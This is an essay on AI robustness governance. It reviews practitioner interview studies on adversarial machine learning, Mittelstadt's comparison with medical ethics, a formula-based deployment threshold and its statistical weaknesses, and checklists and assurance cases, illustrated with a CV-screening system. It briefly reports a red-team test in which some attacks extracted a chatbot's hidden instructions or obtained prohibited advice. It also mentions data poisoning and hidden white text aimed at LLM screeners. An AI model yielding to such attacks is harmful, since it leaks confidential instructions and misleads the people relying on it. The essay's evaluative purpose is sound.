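*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) apparently analysed the same interviews from the point of view of system development. It found that teams often assessed risks once and then forgot about them, which doesn't suit systems that keep changing. Some principles appeared only as indirect aims that nobody could check, although the paper's example is environmental benefit, not reliability. All the interviewees worked for one research agency. The interviewers had sent them the principles beforehand and asked them to pick the three or four most relevant, so the figure of 19 out of 21 reflects what interviewees thought important rather than what they tested.

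Industry seems to have been even less prepared for deliberate attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Three organisations secured their machine-learning systems, 22 did not, and three government bodies gave no clear answer. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. When asked which attack would do the most damage, ten organisations chose data poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the attacks used to calculate robust accuracy scores. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software already protected them.

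Most of these organisations were in fields such as finance and cybersecurity, so others may have been worse prepared. The interviews also didn't cover distribution shift or ordinary image corruption. One engineer asked for something close to a robustness specification: the performance to expect, the likely failures and the worst possible outcome if someone fooled the system.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the reasons. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers whom they had recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues identify three barriers:

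- The interviewees had little reason to learn about attacks and few usable materials. They mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required, and attacks were hardly ever on the list.
- They couldn't judge the risk. Almost none had tried attacking a model before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards.
- Their employers had other priorities and hadn't made anyone clearly responsible. Machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other.

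The first barrier suggests that a written requirement would change more than another statement of principle. However, the study doesn't show that all these developers were wrong to go without defences. Several build models that forecast sales or public finances, and it isn't obvious who would alter the inputs to such a model, or how. By contrast, every job applicant has a motive to manipulate a CV screener. Real attacks can also be crude. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey, cites a study of 15 practitioners that found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use.

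More recent studies don't show whether practice has improved. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The second result is very weak evidence, because only two of the 12 had not worked in machine learning.

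*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* has a larger sample of 128 practitioners. A third of them had audited or assessed robustness, but only 29 (23%) had monitored it after release. The share among all developers is probably lower, since people interested in robustness are more likely to answer questions about auditing it. The low figure for monitoring matters because, as *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) argues, testing before release can't ensure that a system behaves correctly afterwards. None of these studies repeats the 2020 questions with comparable organisations, so they can't show a trend.

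### The comparison with medicine

The gap between principle and practice is more worrying because principles may not work in AI as they do in medicine, where four of them (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) have shaped training and policy for decades. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that principles can't work the same way in AI because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

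The first is a common aim. Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a technology company's main duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals also have budgets, and private companies develop many treatments, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's interests. CV screening supports his contrast with medicine, because the employer pays for the software while the applicant suffers from its mistakes. An employer who still gets 20 good candidates will hardly notice that a parsing error has removed another one.

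Medicine's professional norms have also grown more detailed over centuries, often after abuses, as when Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many fields and have only short, abstract codes. Mittelstadt concludes that their agreement on words such as "fairness" hides deep disagreement about what the words require.

This premise is weaker for robustness. Norms can form quickly, as adaptive evaluation did among researchers who proposed defences for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020. People who disagree about whether a CV screener is robust can also find where they differ by comparing their targets, changes and tolerances, which is harder with a word like "dignity". But adaptive evaluation spread through research papers, and Mink and colleagues' interviewees found such papers hard to understand and apply.

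Mittelstadt's third premise is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and a body of precedents. A principle doesn't imply a specific requirement, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. Even if everyone agrees that a CV screener should be robust, that doesn't justify a 4% threshold. In 2019 most methods for building values into technology had been tried only in universities. Developers now have many more methods, but few have a record of success in commercial use.

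The last premise, that AI lacks legal and professional accountability, is now the most dated. Software developers usually need no licence, so they have none to lose for negligence, as a doctor would. Mittelstadt cites evidence that a code of ethics changes behaviour only when an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. The AI Act now adds outside enforcement. As Paul and Nandy point out, a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Mittelstadt wrote that principles might count as a success if they led to a legal framework with clear duties to put users' interests first. The Act doesn't go that far. An authority also has to decide how much robustness the Act requires before it can fine a company for falling short.

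His argument is convincing if it claims only that principles alone are not enough. He notes that even in medicine, doctors rarely apply the principles directly and instead follow hospital policies that incorporate them. The comparison with medicine therefore also supports giving developers better procedures.

### A threshold by formula

Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* is a set of 43 automatic checks on AI systems that generate text, most of which run before a company releases a new version. Each number in a check must be declared, justified and recorded, so that an auditor can dispute it. For robustness, the share of tests that the system passes must reach

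$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\; \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the pass rate the company claims in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the field.

Suppose the CV company applies this rule with a floor of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.92. If it sets $\delta$ at 0.05, the threshold is 0.87. If it sets $\delta$ at 0.15, the subtraction gives 0.77, so the floor applies and the threshold is 0.80. A system that passes 84% of its tests would fail under the first threshold and pass under the second.

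The company can also lower the threshold by claiming a lower baseline. With $\delta$ still at 0.05, a claimed baseline of 0.85 would bring the threshold down from 0.87 to 0.80, and the system at 84% would pass. Customers may, however, prefer a supplier that claims more.

Only the floor could come from outside the company. Paul and Nandy suggest taking it from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one. A benchmark shows how well other systems scored, but somebody still has to decide which score is good enough for sorting CVs. A second check confirms that the threshold isn't below the floor. The formula already guarantees this, so the check can catch only a threshold entered by hand.

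Like ISO's draft, the rule treats the measured rate as exact. If the system passes 88% of 200 tests, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83.5% to 92.5%. A system whose true rate is 84% has about a 14% chance of reaching 87% on 200 tests. If the team may try again with new tests after each failure, its chance of passing at least once in three tries is about 37%. The company could prevent this by requiring the bottom of the range to be above the threshold, which would mean passing 182 of the 200 tests. Or it could run more tests, but it would need about 4,000 to reduce the margin to one point.

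For bias, Paul and Nandy use a different rule, under which a system passes if changing a demographic detail makes no statistically significant difference to its output. This can favour companies that test less. Suppose a tester submits 50 CVs with "he" and 50 with "she", and the system shortlists 12 of the first group and 8 of the second. With so few CVs, this gap of 8 percentage points isn't statistically significant, so the system passes. With 1,000 CVs in each group, the same gap would be significant and the system would fail. A limit on the size of the gap, together with a minimum number of tests, would avoid this.

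Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two systems, one of them a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. A manual audit had found eight problems in 72 hours. The automatic checks found the same eight in 18 hours, including the 14 hours people spent reviewing the failures. The chatbot's owner had documented and audited it every quarter, but had never tested it against attacks. In a test of 200 attacks, 23% of the attempts to extract its hidden instructions succeeded, as did 8% of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice.

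Paul and Nandy count both results as failures but don't give the threshold, so an auditor can't dispute it. If 8% of attacks succeed, the system has resisted 92% and fails their formula only if the threshold is above 92%.

The best reason for automatic checks is that people can miss changes that make a system less reliable, as happened with the chatbot. Its owner rebuilt the collection of documents behind its answers every week. Over six weeks, the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody reassessed the system because the model hadn't changed. One of the 43 checks detects a change in the documents and calls for a new assessment. This addresses the habit, revealed by the CSIRO interviews, of assessing risks only once. A CV screener that relies on another company's language model needs similar protection, since the supplier may update the model at any time.

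### Checklists and assurance cases

A checklist is less precise but covers more. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* presents one for hiring software, with 94 items and 488 questions, that researchers wrote with a bank's developers and compliance staff. Some of the questions cover events a developer could easily overlook, such as an update to a supplier's model or an applicant's use of hidden white text. But the company still has to choose and justify its robustness threshold, and the checklist offers no way to tell a good justification from a bad one.

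Some checklist items are easy to satisfy without making a system more robust. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists stress tests, drift detection and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The assessor checks whether the company does red teaming, so a company whose system failed every attack could truthfully answer yes. Mittelstadt cites research in which people treated codes of conduct as checklists and followed them literally.

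Other questions may be impossible to answer. The maker of a closed language model only has to give its business customers general information about the model, while the fuller documentation goes to the authorities. The CV company is legally responsible for the finished system but may be unable to find out why the model scores two similar CVs differently. Under the Act, the two companies are expected to fill such gaps by contract, which is difficult for a small buyer with little bargaining power.

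An assurance case is a structured argument backed by evidence. The company states a claim, divides it into smaller claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each. For the CV screener, the main claim might be that a change of layout costs no more than 4% of shortlisted applicants their places. It could depend on three others:

- The parser extracts the same facts from every layout in the test. The evidence is a comparison of its output for 1,000 CVs in ten layouts.
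- The same facts always get nearly the same score. The evidence is a set of repeated runs.
- The ten layouts represent what applicants send. The evidence is a sample of last year's applications.

The third claim is the weakest, because last year's applications don't include a template that becomes popular next month. With a checklist, the company might only have confirmed that its test data were representative. Here a reviewer can see that the main claim fails if the third one does, and can ask for more. The company might respond, for instance, by making the parser send unfamiliar layouts to a recruiter.

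But the company writes the argument and wants it to succeed, so the value of the review depends heavily on whether the reviewer has the time, knowledge and independence to object. The 4% in the main claim also has to come from outside the assurance case, which can only show whether the evidence supports the claim.

| Procedure | What it settles | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Whether this version meets the declared numbers, and when to test again | The numbers, and whether the tests resemble real use |
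| Checklist | Which topics the company must consider and document | Whether the answers are good enough |
| Assurance case | Which evidence each claim depends on | Whether the argument is sound, and whether the claim is strict enough |

Paul and Nandy mention earlier work that used assurance cases to argue that language models meet the Act's robustness requirement, but they object that it did not automate the checks. The CV company could combine all three procedures by using the checklist to find changes it had missed, writing an assurance case for the claims it wants to make, and rerunning the tests that support them whenever the software or the supplier's model changes. If the parser test failed after an update, the company could no longer make its claim about layouts, and the manager who signed off on the system could withdraw the claim or delay the release.
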